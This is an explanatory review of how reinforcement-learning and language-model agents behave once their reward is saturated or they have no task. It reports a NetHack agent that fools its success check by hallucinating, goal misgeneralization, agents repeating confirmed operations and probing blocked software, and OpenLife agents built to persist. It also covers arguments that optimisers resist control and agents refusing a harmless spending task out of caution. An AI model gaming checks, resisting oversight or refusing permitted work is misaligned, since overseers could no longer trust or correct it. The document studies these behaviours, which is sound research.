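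∇_η J = ∇_θ′ J · ∇_η θ′

Here θ′ is the policy's weights after its latest update. The term ∇_η θ′ measures how those weights depend on the intrinsic reward, and ∇_θ′ J measures how the task return depends on the weights.

The learned reward improved scores on most of the 15 Atari games the researchers tried. They chose games on which the ordinary algorithm did well but could still improve, and reported the best of several settings for their own method, so the comparison somewhat favours that method.

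The formula also implies that when the task return is saturated, so that no small change to the policy alters it, ∇_θ′ J is zero and the intrinsic reward stops changing, apart from noise. The policy keeps training on whatever the intrinsic reward favoured at that point. This preference can persist indefinitely unless it begins to lower the task return, in which case ∇_θ′ J would no longer be zero and the algorithm would correct the intrinsic reward.

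Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, trained a reward function over many agent lifetimes. Each lifetime lasted for hundreds of episodes and started with a new random policy and a new task. Only the reward function carried over between lifetimes. Its input could include the agent's entire history, and the policy learned from this reward instead of the task reward.

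In one task, an invisible goal stayed in the same place throughout an agent's lifetime. The learned reward encouraged agents to visit new places until they found the goal, and from then on to go straight back to it. Agents given a count bonus or the ICM prediction-error bonus tended to keep exploring after they found it.

Another task had three objects. A was worth 1 or −1, C was worth the opposite, and B was always worth −0.5. The values of A and C swapped every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the learned reward for going to the best object turned negative and the agent's choices became more random, even though that object was still worth 1. The agent adapted quickly when the values changed.

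The agents in these two tasks had all found the best available reward, but then behaved in opposite ways. One kind settled into consistent behavior because its reward had been trained in worlds with only one goal. The other began to vary its behavior because the best object in its training worlds changed often. How a learned reward makes an agent behave after it succeeds depends on what followed success during training.

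These drives also worked in other agents. The researchers used the reward learned in a version of the three-object task where the values stayed fixed for a lifetime. Agents with reversed controls and agents that used a different learning algorithm both learned useful behaviour from it. By contrast, policies transferred directly did badly with reversed controls.

### A coin at the end of the level

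The designers in these experiments set out to learn a reward, but an ordinary policy can also acquire a drive for the wrong thing, even when its training reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) calls this goal misgeneralization. In a new environment, the agent remains competent but pursues a different goal from the one its designers rewarded.

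Langosco and colleagues' main example is CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to a coin. The coin gives the only reward, 10 points, and ends the level. They trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, so a policy that looks for the coin and a policy that runs to the end both earn full reward in every level. Once an agent does either reliably, its advantages are close to zero, and training does not favor one policy over the other.

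When the researchers moved the coins to random places, the agents generally ignored them and ran to the end. It is hard to say how often, because an agent that only runs right will hit some coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the test on 50,000 new levels. Their trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, compared with 55.50 per cent for a policy that chose blindly among moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right. The small difference could come entirely from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and holes.

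Several of these researchers worked for a company that was testing its own remedy. The algorithm used unrewarded images from the new levels to generate two possible goals, and a person chose between them. This raised the figure to 71.70 per cent, or 65.42 per cent if the agent pursued both goals instead. The remedy is proprietary, so other researchers can't easily check it, but the finding about the ordinary agent matches Langosco and colleagues' results.

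Armstrong and colleagues also describe an agent that ran past the coin and kept jumping against the right-hand wall, with the coin in view behind it. It had reached the place where its reward had always been, and it had time left before the level ended at step 1,000. If it had the same design as Langosco and colleagues' agents, it had no memory, so it couldn't detect how long it had been at the wall without reward.

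The two parts of Langosco and colleagues' agents learned different drives. The actor chose actions, and the critic estimated how much reward was still to come. The critic gave its highest estimates near the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. The researchers then made the wall passable. If the actor had shared the critic's preference, it would have stayed at the wall or come back to it. Instead, the agent continued through the wall to the right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

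Another of their games rewarded agents for opening chests, each of which used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys it had already collected, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

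### How much variety breaks the tie

A few training levels that separate the two goals can change what an agent learns. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more random levels reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar result without any fully random levels. When the coin could be anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of a level, agents learned to find it anywhere. Mazes required more variation. Agents trained with cheese somewhere in the upper right corner kept using the corner as a guide unless that region was quite large.

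Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a little variety in training levels may not be enough to prevent an agent from learning the wrong goal. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and the wrong goal leads to worse behaviour in 1 per cent of training levels. An agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere then loses at most 0.01 on average. Training seldom gets within 0.01 of the maximum, so it can easily end with such an agent, just as it can when both goals earn exactly the same return.

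They measured the threshold in three grid worlds. In one, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner, and ordinary training produced mice that went to the corner until about 10 per cent of levels had the cheese elsewhere. The threshold was also about 10 per cent in their version of keys and chests, but only about 1 per cent when the false clue was a dish that usually stood under the cheese. These figures only roughly match the 2 per cent that Langosco and colleagues found for CoinRun, so there doesn't seem to be a single safe proportion.

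The researchers also tried choosing training levels with an adversary that looks for high regret, the gap between the best possible return and the agent's actual return. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so it trains on more of those levels. When 1 per cent of the starting levels were of this kind, every version of the method taught the mouse to find the cheese in the corner task.

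Measuring regret requires knowing the best possible return, which the adversary has to estimate from the best result so far. In keys and chests, agents rarely opened enough chests by luck for that estimate to be accurate, and one version of the method did worse than ordinary training. The method also fails if no training level distinguishes the goals, unless the adversary can create levels that do.

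### An oracle met while hallucinating

A language model can also supply the reward. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) gave Meta's Llama 2 pairs of messages from the dungeon game NetHack and asked which message in each pair it preferred. They trained a reward model to reproduce its choices, and reduced the reward for a message each time it recurred within an episode. Agents trained on this reward alone scored higher in the game than agents trained on the score itself, and they also killed more monsters and survived longer.

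In the hardest task, an agent received 50 points for finding the oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. Agents trained on the task reward, with or without random network distillation, made no progress. Agents trained on the task reward and the language model's preferences succeeded about 30 per cent of the time, but almost never left the first level. They waited for a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen, then killed and ate it. While hallucinating, a player sees monsters as other characters. If the agent stood peacefully near a monster for long enough, the monster might look like the oracle, and the game's check would record a success.

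This is tampering because it changes the check's input without bringing the agent closer to the oracle. Klissarov and colleagues call it misalignment by composition. Neither reward led to the trick by itself. Training on the language model's preferences taught the agent to fight and survive for thousands of turns, and the task reward then reinforced an unintended use of those skills.

The result depended on the wording of the instructions to Llama 2. When the researchers rephrased them without substantially changing their meaning, the new agents went down the dungeon and looked for the real oracle. A designer comparing the two sets of instructions would have had little chance of telling which would lead agents to hallucinate.

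### Does an agent come to want reward?

Researchers disagree about what an agent has learned to pursue by the time its reward stops rising. The simplest answer is that it pursues reward itself. Such an agent would have no reason to prefer one policy that gets the full task reward over another, but it would take any new opportunity to raise the reward signal or make it more secure.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) note that textbooks commonly describe reinforcement learning as producing agents whose goal is to maximise return. They argue that a trained model almost surely fails to meet its training objective, because the network may be unable to represent the best policy, the training data are only a sample of the world, and training stops before it finds the best weights. The model would meet the objective only if none of these limitations made it perform worse.

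That is a strict test, since an agent fails it by making one bad move in one rare situation. It doesn't show how far an agent will stray or in what direction. It also measures only lost reward, so it can't distinguish between policies that earn the same reward. Maier and colleagues also argue that strongly optimised systems would resist control, partly because staying in operation helps with almost any goal, but that is a separate argument that needs its own evidence.

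The hallucinating agents may not have been pursuing reward. Their training rewarded hallucinating just as it would have rewarded finding the oracle, so they could have learned to hallucinate without any concept of reward. A better test would offer an agent a way to get reward that its training had never rewarded. CoinRun doesn't provide such a test either, because the agents could not know that reaching the wall no longer earned reward.

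"Reward Is Not the Optimization Target" (Alex Turner, 2022) argues more generally that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, much as a treat strengthens a dog's habit, and that this need not create a desire for reward. Turner expects training to leave a collection of tendencies that particular situations set off. An agent's behavior in its spare time would then depend mostly on what is in front of it. The agent that tried to collect the keys in its own inventory fits this description well, since the sight of a key seems to have been enough to set off collecting.

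### One goal or many tendencies

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a different possibility, that training might produce a network that itself searches for actions and judges them by its own objective. That objective only has to agree with the training reward in situations that occur during training. When it could earn no more task reward, such an agent would pursue its own objective by whatever means the new situation offered, and a change of surroundings wouldn't distract it for long.

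CoinRun is often cited in discussions of learned drives, but Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate learned search, and that goal misgeneralization can happen without it. The agent's actor and critic disagreed, which is evidence against a single objective governing the whole agent. However, the networks were small and had no memory, so they are a poor guide to what larger systems might learn.

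Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested how consistent learned preferences are. They trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes. Some learned one goal, such as a red cross, and others learned two goals in succession. They then placed each agent in mazes containing two objects, covering all 276 pairs from a set of 24. Some objects had a colour or shape the agent had never seen. During training, each agent was rewarded for reaching one object at a time, so it was never taught how to choose between two.

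The agents' choices were still consistent. The researchers scored each object using three-quarters of an agent's pairs, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. These predictions were right 89.73 per cent of the time. An internal objective would produce this kind of consistency, but so would separate attractions to colours and shapes that add together. The researchers' own model of the agents is additive and fits well.

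The model also accounts for the effect of an agent's history. In a simplified version, an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape. Training on a goal raises both equally until the goal's value reaches a fixed level, say 4, and then stops. An agent trained on red crosses ends up with 2 for red and 2 for crosses. If it then trains on black crosses, its new goal is already worth 2 because of its shape. Training adds the missing 2 in equal parts, so black rises to 1 and crosses to 3. Red stays at 2 because no red object appears in the second stage. The agent therefore prefers a red ring to a black ring, although its most recent training was on black objects.

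In Brown and Young's trained agents, values from the first stage persisted. A feature shared by both goals became stronger, which left less value for the new feature to acquire. An old drive can survive because the agent can reach the ceiling of the new task reward without giving up that drive.

### Can anyone foresee the drives?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that the preferences of a powerful AI system will be related to its training in ways too complicated to foresee. They compare this to human evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced people who enjoy ice cream and artificial sweeteners. Langosco and colleagues similarly note that people tend to care more about food or love than about their number of descendants. On this view, an agent with a saturated reward will still pursue something, but its designers can't work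 out what by studying the reward.

Brown and Young's results are the most direct evidence against a strong version of this claim. Their full model uses 57 fitted parameters to predict the preferences of 298 agents, including some trained with distracting objects in the maze. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two stages. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so an agent's preferences depended more on which goals it had trained on than on which came first.

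But these predictions came from watching many similar agents, in a world where the researchers knew every colour and shape in advance. Each agent was also trained only once, so the experiment can't separate the effect of its training history from chance. Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with systems that will have options nothing like those in their training, just as people now have sweeteners that our ancestors never encountered. An unfamiliar shade or shape in a maze differs much less from what an agent saw in training.

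Even in mazes, a pattern found in one set of agents may not hold in another. Brown and Young found that shape usually influenced their agents' choices more than colour did. In an earlier study, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent chose the gem, which matched the original line in colour but not shape, 89 per cent of the time. Both studies used convolutional networks and the same learning algorithm, PPO.

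## Language-model agents with no task or a finished one

A language-model agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a file editor or a web browser. A program runs the tools the model requests and returns the results as text. While the agent runs, its weights stay fixed and it usually receives no reward, so it has no novelty bonus to collect and no internal need to satisfy. Without a task, its behaviour comes from habits formed in training, some of them on prompts it had already mastered, and from whatever its instructions and the text so far suggest. Observing the agent does not show whether those habits serve a single goal or are many separate tendencies.

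Most experiments give the agent no task, which is an imperfect substitute for a finished task, as it was for game-playing agents. A language model with no task also has to guess what the experimenter wants, and it may have no accepted way to stop.

### What keeps the agent running

A language model writes a reply and then does nothing until a person or a program sends it more text, whereas a game-playing agent has to choose an action at every step until the episode ends. In *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, Presgraves (2026) rated six AI systems from 0 to 5, both when engaged by a user and when idle. Three task agents (Claude Code, Manus and Hermes) averaged 2.3 to 2.4 when engaged and 0.6 to 1.9 when idle, and everything they did while idle came from a schedule. Only Airi, a companion program that Presgraves developed, stayed active without a schedule. Presgraves was also the only rater. The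 ratings of the other five systems rest mainly on documentation, so they describe the products' design more than their tested behavior.

To see what a model does when it has no task left, an experimenter has to build a loop that keeps calling it. The design of that loop determines whether the agent can stop and what is available to it if it can't.

### Eighteen runs in a loop

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models in a loop of this kind, three times each for ten cycles. The agents could save notes in a memory, look them up and message a human operator, who replied but did not start conversations. After each response, the program called the agent again with its full history and treated the response as the agent's private note to itself.

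Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns:

| Model | Building projects | Experimenting on itself | Philosophising about its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In one o3 run, the agent began with the behaviour of ant colonies and invented a search algorithm in which simulated ants leave "negative pheromones" to warn others away from bad routes. It worked out when the algorithm would be stable and wrote a Python program to test it. It had no way to run the program, so it traced the code by hand and found four bugs.

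One of the Gemini agents tested whether it could predict its own behaviour. It predicted that it would start the next cycle by messaging the operator, but it started by reading its notes. It then changed the experiment to predict only the type of action. A Claude Opus agent started with the Ship of Theseus, a puzzle about whether an object survives the replacement of its parts, moved on to theories of consciousness, and ended with the idea that its conversation with the operator was finite.

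Three of the six models each showed the same pattern in all three of their runs. If the pattern in each run were random, with the same overall frequencies, three or more models would be this consistent only about 3 per cent of the time. The models therefore probably do differ, although three runs per model is a small sample.

### How much the set-up suggested

The instructions made these results more likely. They told each agent that it was "designed for continuous exploration", that it existed in cycles and that it had to choose what to explore. An agent that follows these instructions has the task of exploring, and its own existence in cycles is an obvious subject. The program also called the agent again after every response, so it couldn't stop and remain idle. Szeider's three patterns include no category for idleness.

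The operator supplied some of the content. The operator told the Gemini agent that its purpose was unguided exploration and, when asked, gave it examples of emergence, the topic around which the agent built its model of itself. The Opus agent's thoughts about finitude came after the operator mentioned being mortal in a reply. Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus sent the operator about eight messages per run and Gemini five, compared with two for GPT-5 and fewer than one for o3. The models that wrote most often were also those that never settled on building projects. The correspondence may have encouraged introspection, or introspective agents may have had more to ask.

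Szeider also set the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, between 0 and 0.2. A low temperature makes repeated runs more alike, so three matching runs are weaker evidence of a fixed tendency than they seem. But low temperature can't fully explain the matching runs, because Grok 4 ran at temperature 0 and still showed all three patterns.

No agent asked the operator for more abilities, which is informative because they could have. None tried to continue past the end of its session either, but they had no obvious way to do so.

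The agents often described feelings about their work, such as a sense of accomplishment or of being drawn to a subject. A later experiment, described in Szeider (2026), *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?*, gives a reason not to treat these descriptions as reports of drives. Four models had to submit data to a checker that rejected every attempt with a new requirement, and with each tool call they rated how unpleasant the situation was on a scale from 1 to 7. Some agents also had a tool described as clearing their internal buffers and restoring their equilibrium, but it only returned a reassuring message. After using it, they lowered their ratings by 1.17 points on average, while a neutral status check had little effect. Either the ratings don't reflect an internal state or a sentence of text is enough to change that state, and in both cases what an agent writes about its motives is a poor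 guide to what it will do next.

### Reading without acting

Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, found agents to be far less industrious. They gave ten models a folder of files from an invented public service: a city's participatory budget, a hospital's ward plan, a college's course catalogue or a programme for monitoring waterways. Each folder contained useful work to do, such as decisions awaiting review and gaps in the records. The agents could list, read and write files, create folders, run simple Python programs, or stop by calling "finish".

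Three of the four prompts left the choice to the agent: "Do what you want", "You have no assigned task", and an instruction to explore and decide what to do. The fourth asked for a short text file summarising the folder. There were 15 runs for each combination of model, folder and prompt, or 2,400 in total, and each run lasted up to 50 turns.

Exploration took up 84.1 per cent of all turns. Much of it was not exploration in the sense of earlier sections, because the agent spent 27.3 per cent of all turns re-reading files. Nothing in the folder changed unless the agent changed it. A count bonus would have given the agent less and less incentive to return to these files, and a reward for learning progress would soon have given it none.

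In the open-ended runs, 96.9 per cent of agents read the records, but only 18.7 per cent produced a file or set themselves a task. When given the explicit task, 86.0 per cent produced something, but only half read the records they were supposed to summarise.

Kozachek and Srivastava also sorted the open-ended runs by how they ended. They classed 80.3 per cent as idle, meaning that the agent wrote no file and kept acting until it ran out of turns or time. In one of these runs, Mistral Small repeated the same actions for all 50 turns and on the last turn re-read the introductory file it had opened on the first. In only 2.7 per cent of runs did the agent read at least five of the records, write nothing and choose to stop. Another 6.3 per cent produced only boilerplate, such as a file containing "hello world". In 9.3 per cent the agent wrote something that agreed with the records, and in 1.4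 per cent it wrote something that contradicted them.

In some runs, the agent may have done nothing because it could not ask for work. In 32.4 per cent of the open-ended runs, it wrote in its reasoning that it needed an instruction, but the researchers had given it no way to ask a user for one. In just over half of the runs, the agent wrote no file and stated neither that it needed an instruction nor that it should leave the files alone.

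### The same models in a nearly empty folder

Diana Kozachek had already studied the same ten models in *Do what you want* (2026). In that study's 1,000 runs, the folder contained almost nothing to work on. Kozachek and Srivastava reanalysed those runs with the same 50-turn limit and the same rules, so they could measure what difference it makes to have useful work available. The table shows the share of open-ended runs in which an agent produced a file or set itself a task, for six of the models and for all ten together:

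| Model | Nearly empty folder (%) | Public-service records (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 98.7 | 90.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.3 | 33.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.7 | 32.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.0 | 18.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.0 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| All ten models | 16.0 | 18.7 |

The small overall difference could be due to chance. Individual models changed by up to 22 points, in both directions, but their ranking stayed much the same. The tendency to produce things without a task seems to depend more on the model than on whether anything needs doing.

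A high rate doesn't indicate useful initiative. More than half of Apertus's open-ended runs produced only boilerplate. In a typical Llama run, the agent listed folders on 36 of 50 turns, created four empty folders and wrote the same generic file three times.

The records did change how often agents tested the limits of their environment, for example by trying to import blocked software. Agents did this in 0.87 turns per run in the nearly empty folder and 0.34 turns per run when they had records to read. But this result depends on the wording of the prompt. When the researchers reworded the prompts in the nearly empty folder without changing their meaning, one model's rate fell from around three turns per run to almost zero.

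Rewording the prompt also changed how often agents produced something. Across four rewordings and four folders, Llama's rate ranged from 30 to 100 per cent. In the education folder, Qwen stated a need for instructions in 60 per cent of runs with the original prompt, in none with one rewording and in all with another. The kind of file each model wrote did not change. Llama's finished files were always boilerplate, and the few that Qwen wrote agreed with the records.

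A further 600 runs used the prompt "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing". Nine of the models behaved almost exactly as they had with no task. The tenth, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had replaced Claude Sonnet 4, which was no longer available. It worked on at least one of the outstanding problems in 87 per cent of its runs, compared with 3.1 per cent for the other nine combined. In 35 per cent of its runs it also wrote files that contradicted the records, which none of the others did. Most agents in the main experiment may therefore have been passive because of the choice of models, many of which were small or old by the standards of 2026.

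### Why the two pictures differ

Szeider's agents invented algorithms and developed theories about themselves, while most of Kozachek and Srivastava's re-read files until their time ran out. Claude Sonnet 4 was in both experiments and behaved differently in each, so the choice of models seems unlikely to explain the whole difference, even though Szeider used six of the strongest available in mid-2025. In Szeider's loop, Claude Sonnet 4 experimented on itself in two runs and philosophised in one. In the public-service folders, it typically read each file once, wrote a single summary and stopped, and in one run it finished on the ninth turn.

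The set-up matters even when the model is the same. Szeider's instructions told agents to explore and gave them no way to stop, while Kozachek and Srivastava's shortest prompt was four words long and came with a "finish" action. Szeider's agents had an empty memory and someone to write to, so the easiest thing for them to produce was text about themselves. Kozachek and Srivastava's agents had folders of somebody else's work, which they might have hesitated to alter. Szeider's agents also ended each cycle by writing a note for the next one, which encouraged them to carry a project forward. The file-reading agents could go through all 50 turns without making a plan.

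The two studies also used different measures. Szeider gave each run as a whole one of three active labels. Kozachek and Srivastava labelled each turn by fixed rules and then checked which files existed at the end. An agent that wrote ten pages about consciousness but left no file behind would count as a philosopher in the first study and as idle in the second.

*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes an intermediate case, an agent that generates its own tasks. The agent could propose and solve tasks, but it was sensitive to the wording of its prompt and tended to set itself repetitive tasks.

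Context can also affect what an agent chooses once it acts. In *AI Agents Decline Free Beer but Have a Big Heart*, Cesarano, Andersson and colleagues gave eleven agents the details of a payment card with $5 on it and asked them to spend the money however they liked. Seven refused, mostly citing security or their lack of personal needs, and one stalled. The other three donated the money to charity. One of them, a ChatGPT agent with access to memories of a user who worked in cybersecurity, chose the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and explained that the cause suited the user's field. With memory switched off, the same agent chose Doctors Without Borders. The paper appeared at a humorous venue and reports only one trial per set-up, so its counts are weak evidence. Still, the refusals suggest that caution learned in training can also determine what an agent does with spare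 resources.

### Two copies in conversation

Anthropic has repeatedly tested what its Claude models do when two copies talk to each other with no set topic. In the system card for Claude Opus 4, a report published with the model in May 2025, Anthropic describes giving the copies prompts such as "You have complete freedom". The copies soon turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence in 90 to 100 per cent of conversations, then moved to effusive gratitude and spiritual or poetic language. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, and many consisted of emoji or blank space. Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and reports that it arose without intentional training.

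*The Claude Bliss Attractor*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that training gave Claude a slight bias towards spiritual subjects, and that the bias accumulates when two copies respond to each other. For example, if every turn made spiritual language 10 per cent more frequent, it would be about twice as frequent after 7 turns and 17 times as frequent after 30. A bias that is visible at the end of a long conversation may therefore be barely detectable in an ordinary reply.

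The experimenters chose the length of the conversation. When Anthropic let the copies of Opus 4 end it at any time, the copies did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but usually stopped before the spiritual stage that had seemed attractive.

Opus 4 also reached the spiritual bliss state in automated safety tests that gave it a particular task or role. It did so within 50 turns in about 13 per cent of interactions. In these interactions, the habit displaced the task instead of only affecting choices between actions that served the task equally well.

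Anthropic repeated the experiment with newer models for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026. It ran 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model. The results changed greatly from one generation to the next:

| Model | Most common topic | A frequent ending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Spiritual bliss (32%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The performative side of the exchange (46%) | Single emoji (57%) |
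| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty about its own experience (50%) | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to conclude (55%) |

Spiritual bliss disappeared from the 4.5 generation onwards. Consciousness was the main topic in 72 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, but in under 5 per cent for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Conversations averaged 1,306 emoji for Opus 4.1, 0.2 for Opus 4.5 and 37 for Mythos Preview. A forecast based on 2025 models would have been wrong within a year, even for models from the same company.

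Mythos Preview may have struggled to end conversations partly because of how the conversations were set up. In one, two copies of the model wrote a sonnet together, agreed to end there, and then kept exchanging goodbyes. If a program requires 30 turns and the speakers finish after ten, they still have to produce 20 more.

Anthropic found that its models generally lacked direction when they had no external objective. Some pairs of models invented a small task or question, abandoned it within a few turns, and then signalled that they wanted to end the exchange or drifted into repetition. These results are closer to Kozachek and Srivastava's than to Szeider's.

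In a related test, a user sent Mythos Preview the word "hi" over and over. No reply could accomplish much, so the model had unusually little to gain from effort. For about seven turns it remarked on the pattern. It then chose a way to fill the time, such as a serial story about animals, and made it more elaborate over the next 50 to 100 turns, often building to a climax at a round number. Eventually its replies shrank to one or two emoji or just "hi". In earlier, informal tests, Opus 4 had offered facts about each successive number, and Opus 4.6 had written musical parodies.

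### Weeks instead of turns

Longer experiments show whether a self-chosen activity lasts, though the evidence is less controlled. In *Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments*, Ou (2026) told coding agents to choose what to do on a clean computer. For 42 rounds, the agent completed a project, restarted, looked at what it had left behind and set itself a new goal. Claude always built versions of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, always built a to-do app. The themes stayed the same when Ou restarted the experiment on a fresh machine, although the programming language sometimes changed.

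Both agents kept adding to their programs until the code became unmanageable. When Ou advised Claude to spend about 80 per cent of its effort improving existing work and 20 per cent exploring, Claude went deeper into the mathematics of such simulations instead of continually adding features. Ou describes only one comparison with the 80/20 advice and doesn't report how many times the experiment was repeated.

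Ou also ran a team of agents on a software project for a week. One agent proposed goals, another wrote the code, a third tested it and a fourth wrote the documentation. The changes started out substantial but became trivial, such as renaming a variable or handling an error that could never occur. The team resembled an agent whose task is close to saturation, because useful improvements within the existing design had become scarce while the work continued at the same pace. But the team could not declare the product finished, because the setup required new goals after every round.

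In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) kept six agents running on the open internet for about twelve weeks. A timer woke each agent periodically, and the agents could use messaging services, online accounts and their own long-term memory. Each call to the language model used part of a fixed monthly budget, and the researchers treated running out as death. The researchers report that the agents shifted from reacting to others towards spontaneous activity, developed distinct characters and earned some outside income for the first time.

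The researchers assigned these agents no task but built each one for the purpose of persisting. They also removed default instructions that framed the agent as an assistant, that discouraged self-preservation and that kept it silent unless addressed. The budget resembles the energy limits given to empowerment agents, but it affects a language model only through what the model reads about the budget and through the program that stops calling the model when the budget runs out.

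In one early episode, the loop itself created work. A timer woke the first agent every five minutes, and dozens of times a night it read its diary, worked out who it was and went back to sleep, which used up most of its daily budget. After the researchers lengthened the interval, the agent named itself Sami and rewrote its identity file as a greeting to the next self to wake up.

Masumori and colleagues call the project a proof of concept, not a controlled experiment. People created accounts for the agents, repaired failures and made changes the agents requested. The agents could also learn they were part of an artificial-life project, and several discussed the research. Their spontaneous behavior is therefore evidence of what language models can sustain with help and encouragement, but only weak evidence of what they would do by default.

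### Holding a quantity at a set point

A set-point task resembles reward saturation more closely than having no task does. The language model has to keep a quantity near a target over many steps, as agents with a homeostatic reward do with their internal variables. If the model keeps collecting once the quantity is on target, it shows a tendency that its instructions don't support.

Experimenters have found that models with several objectives to balance over long runs tended to switch to pursuing one and neglect the rest, even when the penalties for neglect began to outweigh the gains. A satisfied agent would not do this, and tie-breaking does not explain it because the agent loses reward.

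The cause of the flip is uncertain. The model may have learned in training that a larger number is usually better. Or it may be imitating its own earlier actions, which are part of the text it continues, so that a run of similar actions makes another one more likely. Imitation would also explain why agents re-read files endlessly and why some conversations end up as emoji. An experimenter could test this explanation by replacing the model's record of its past actions with a more varied one and checking whether the flip still happens.

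### Carrying on after the work is done

Several studies from 2026 directly examine agents that keep going after finishing a task. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) lists this among agent failures as a "termination miss", in which an agent gives its final answer and then keeps reasoning or using tools.

*OptionWorld* (2026), which tests language models as personal assistants over simulated weeks, gives the clearest counts of how often agents repeat finished work. In 33 runs, agents repeated operations that the system had already accepted as complete. They did this for 69 separate goals, and the system rejected 106 of the repeated operations. One agent carried out an operation on day 6, received confirmation on day 7, and then tried to reuse the same authorisation on days 7, 9 and 13.

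The benchmark scored 40 of the 69 goals as successes, so in these cases the agent did extra work that did not affect its score, as a saturated reward permits. However, 59 of the 69 cases came from Gemini, so the behavior was far from universal.

An agent that repeats a completed operation may have lost track of the confirmation and believe that the job is still open, so the repetition doesn't necessarily mean that it has a drive to keep working. *OptionWorld* classes such repetition as an error in tracking the state of the world, along with the opposite mistake of treating a temporary obstacle as permanent.

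User complaints suggest that agents often keep running needlessly. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorted user reports of agent failures and found that 15.4 per cent described agents that kept running or using resources without meaningful progress, while 4.5 per cent described agents that stopped too soon. One user's agent repeatedly tried to stop itself but stayed stuck in a loop. These figures are shares of complaints, not of all runs, and many of the agents had probably not finished their tasks. People may also be more likely to complain about an agent that runs up a bill than about one that stops early.

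In tests, stopping too early can be a larger problem than continuing needlessly. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) measures both by starting agents on each task from two points, one with the work complete and one with something still missing. From the incomplete starting point, a comparison controller stopped without adequate support in 40 of 66 runs, while a controller designed to stop only with evidence of completion never stopped without adequate support. Such a rule could also make an agent continue when the work is complete but the evidence is hard to obtain, so a designer has to check both starting points.

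*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) offers a way to separate ignorance from persistence in coding agents. It gives them various obstacles, including a report of a bug that is already absent from the code. The right response is to check the behaviour in question and report the mismatch. The benchmark examines only what an agent does after it has seen enough evidence to know what to do. If it keeps editing the code after just watching it work correctly, a lack of information doesn't explain why. The benchmark also distinguishes agents that choose to stop from those that run out of budget.

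## Whether an agent with full reward keeps acting to protect it

An agent that repeats a completed operation may have lost track of it, but repetition can also make sense if the agent thinks the job is done and isn't certain. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an AI whose only goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises the problem using ten paperclips instead. Once the AI has apparently made the ten, trying to become more certain of it is always worth more than stopping. Bostrom fears that such an AI could turn most of the world's resources into equipment for its goal.

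### The value of the last doubt

Suppose an agent earns 1 point if ten paperclips exist at the end of the day and 0 otherwise. It puts the probability that they will exist at 0.999, and could raise this to 0.9999 by recounting them and replacing any that are missing. This would raise its expected reward by 0.0009 points, so an agent that maximises expected reward will recount if the penalty for doing so is smaller than that. Although the designer sees a finished task and a full score, the agent can still increase its expected reward by doing more.

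The gains from recounting shrink quickly. If each recount removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt, the second gains the agent 0.00009 points and the third 0.000009, and all of them together can't gain it more than 0.001. If each recount also loses the agent a millionth of a point, it stops after three, and it would continue forever only if recounting lost it nothing.

An agent that collects reward at every step has more to protect. Suppose it earns 1 point per step, which is the most it can get, and after each step there is a probability h that the reward stops for good. Its expected return is

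V = 1/(1 − γ(1 − h))

The table shows what it would gain by reducing h from 0.001 to 0.0001:

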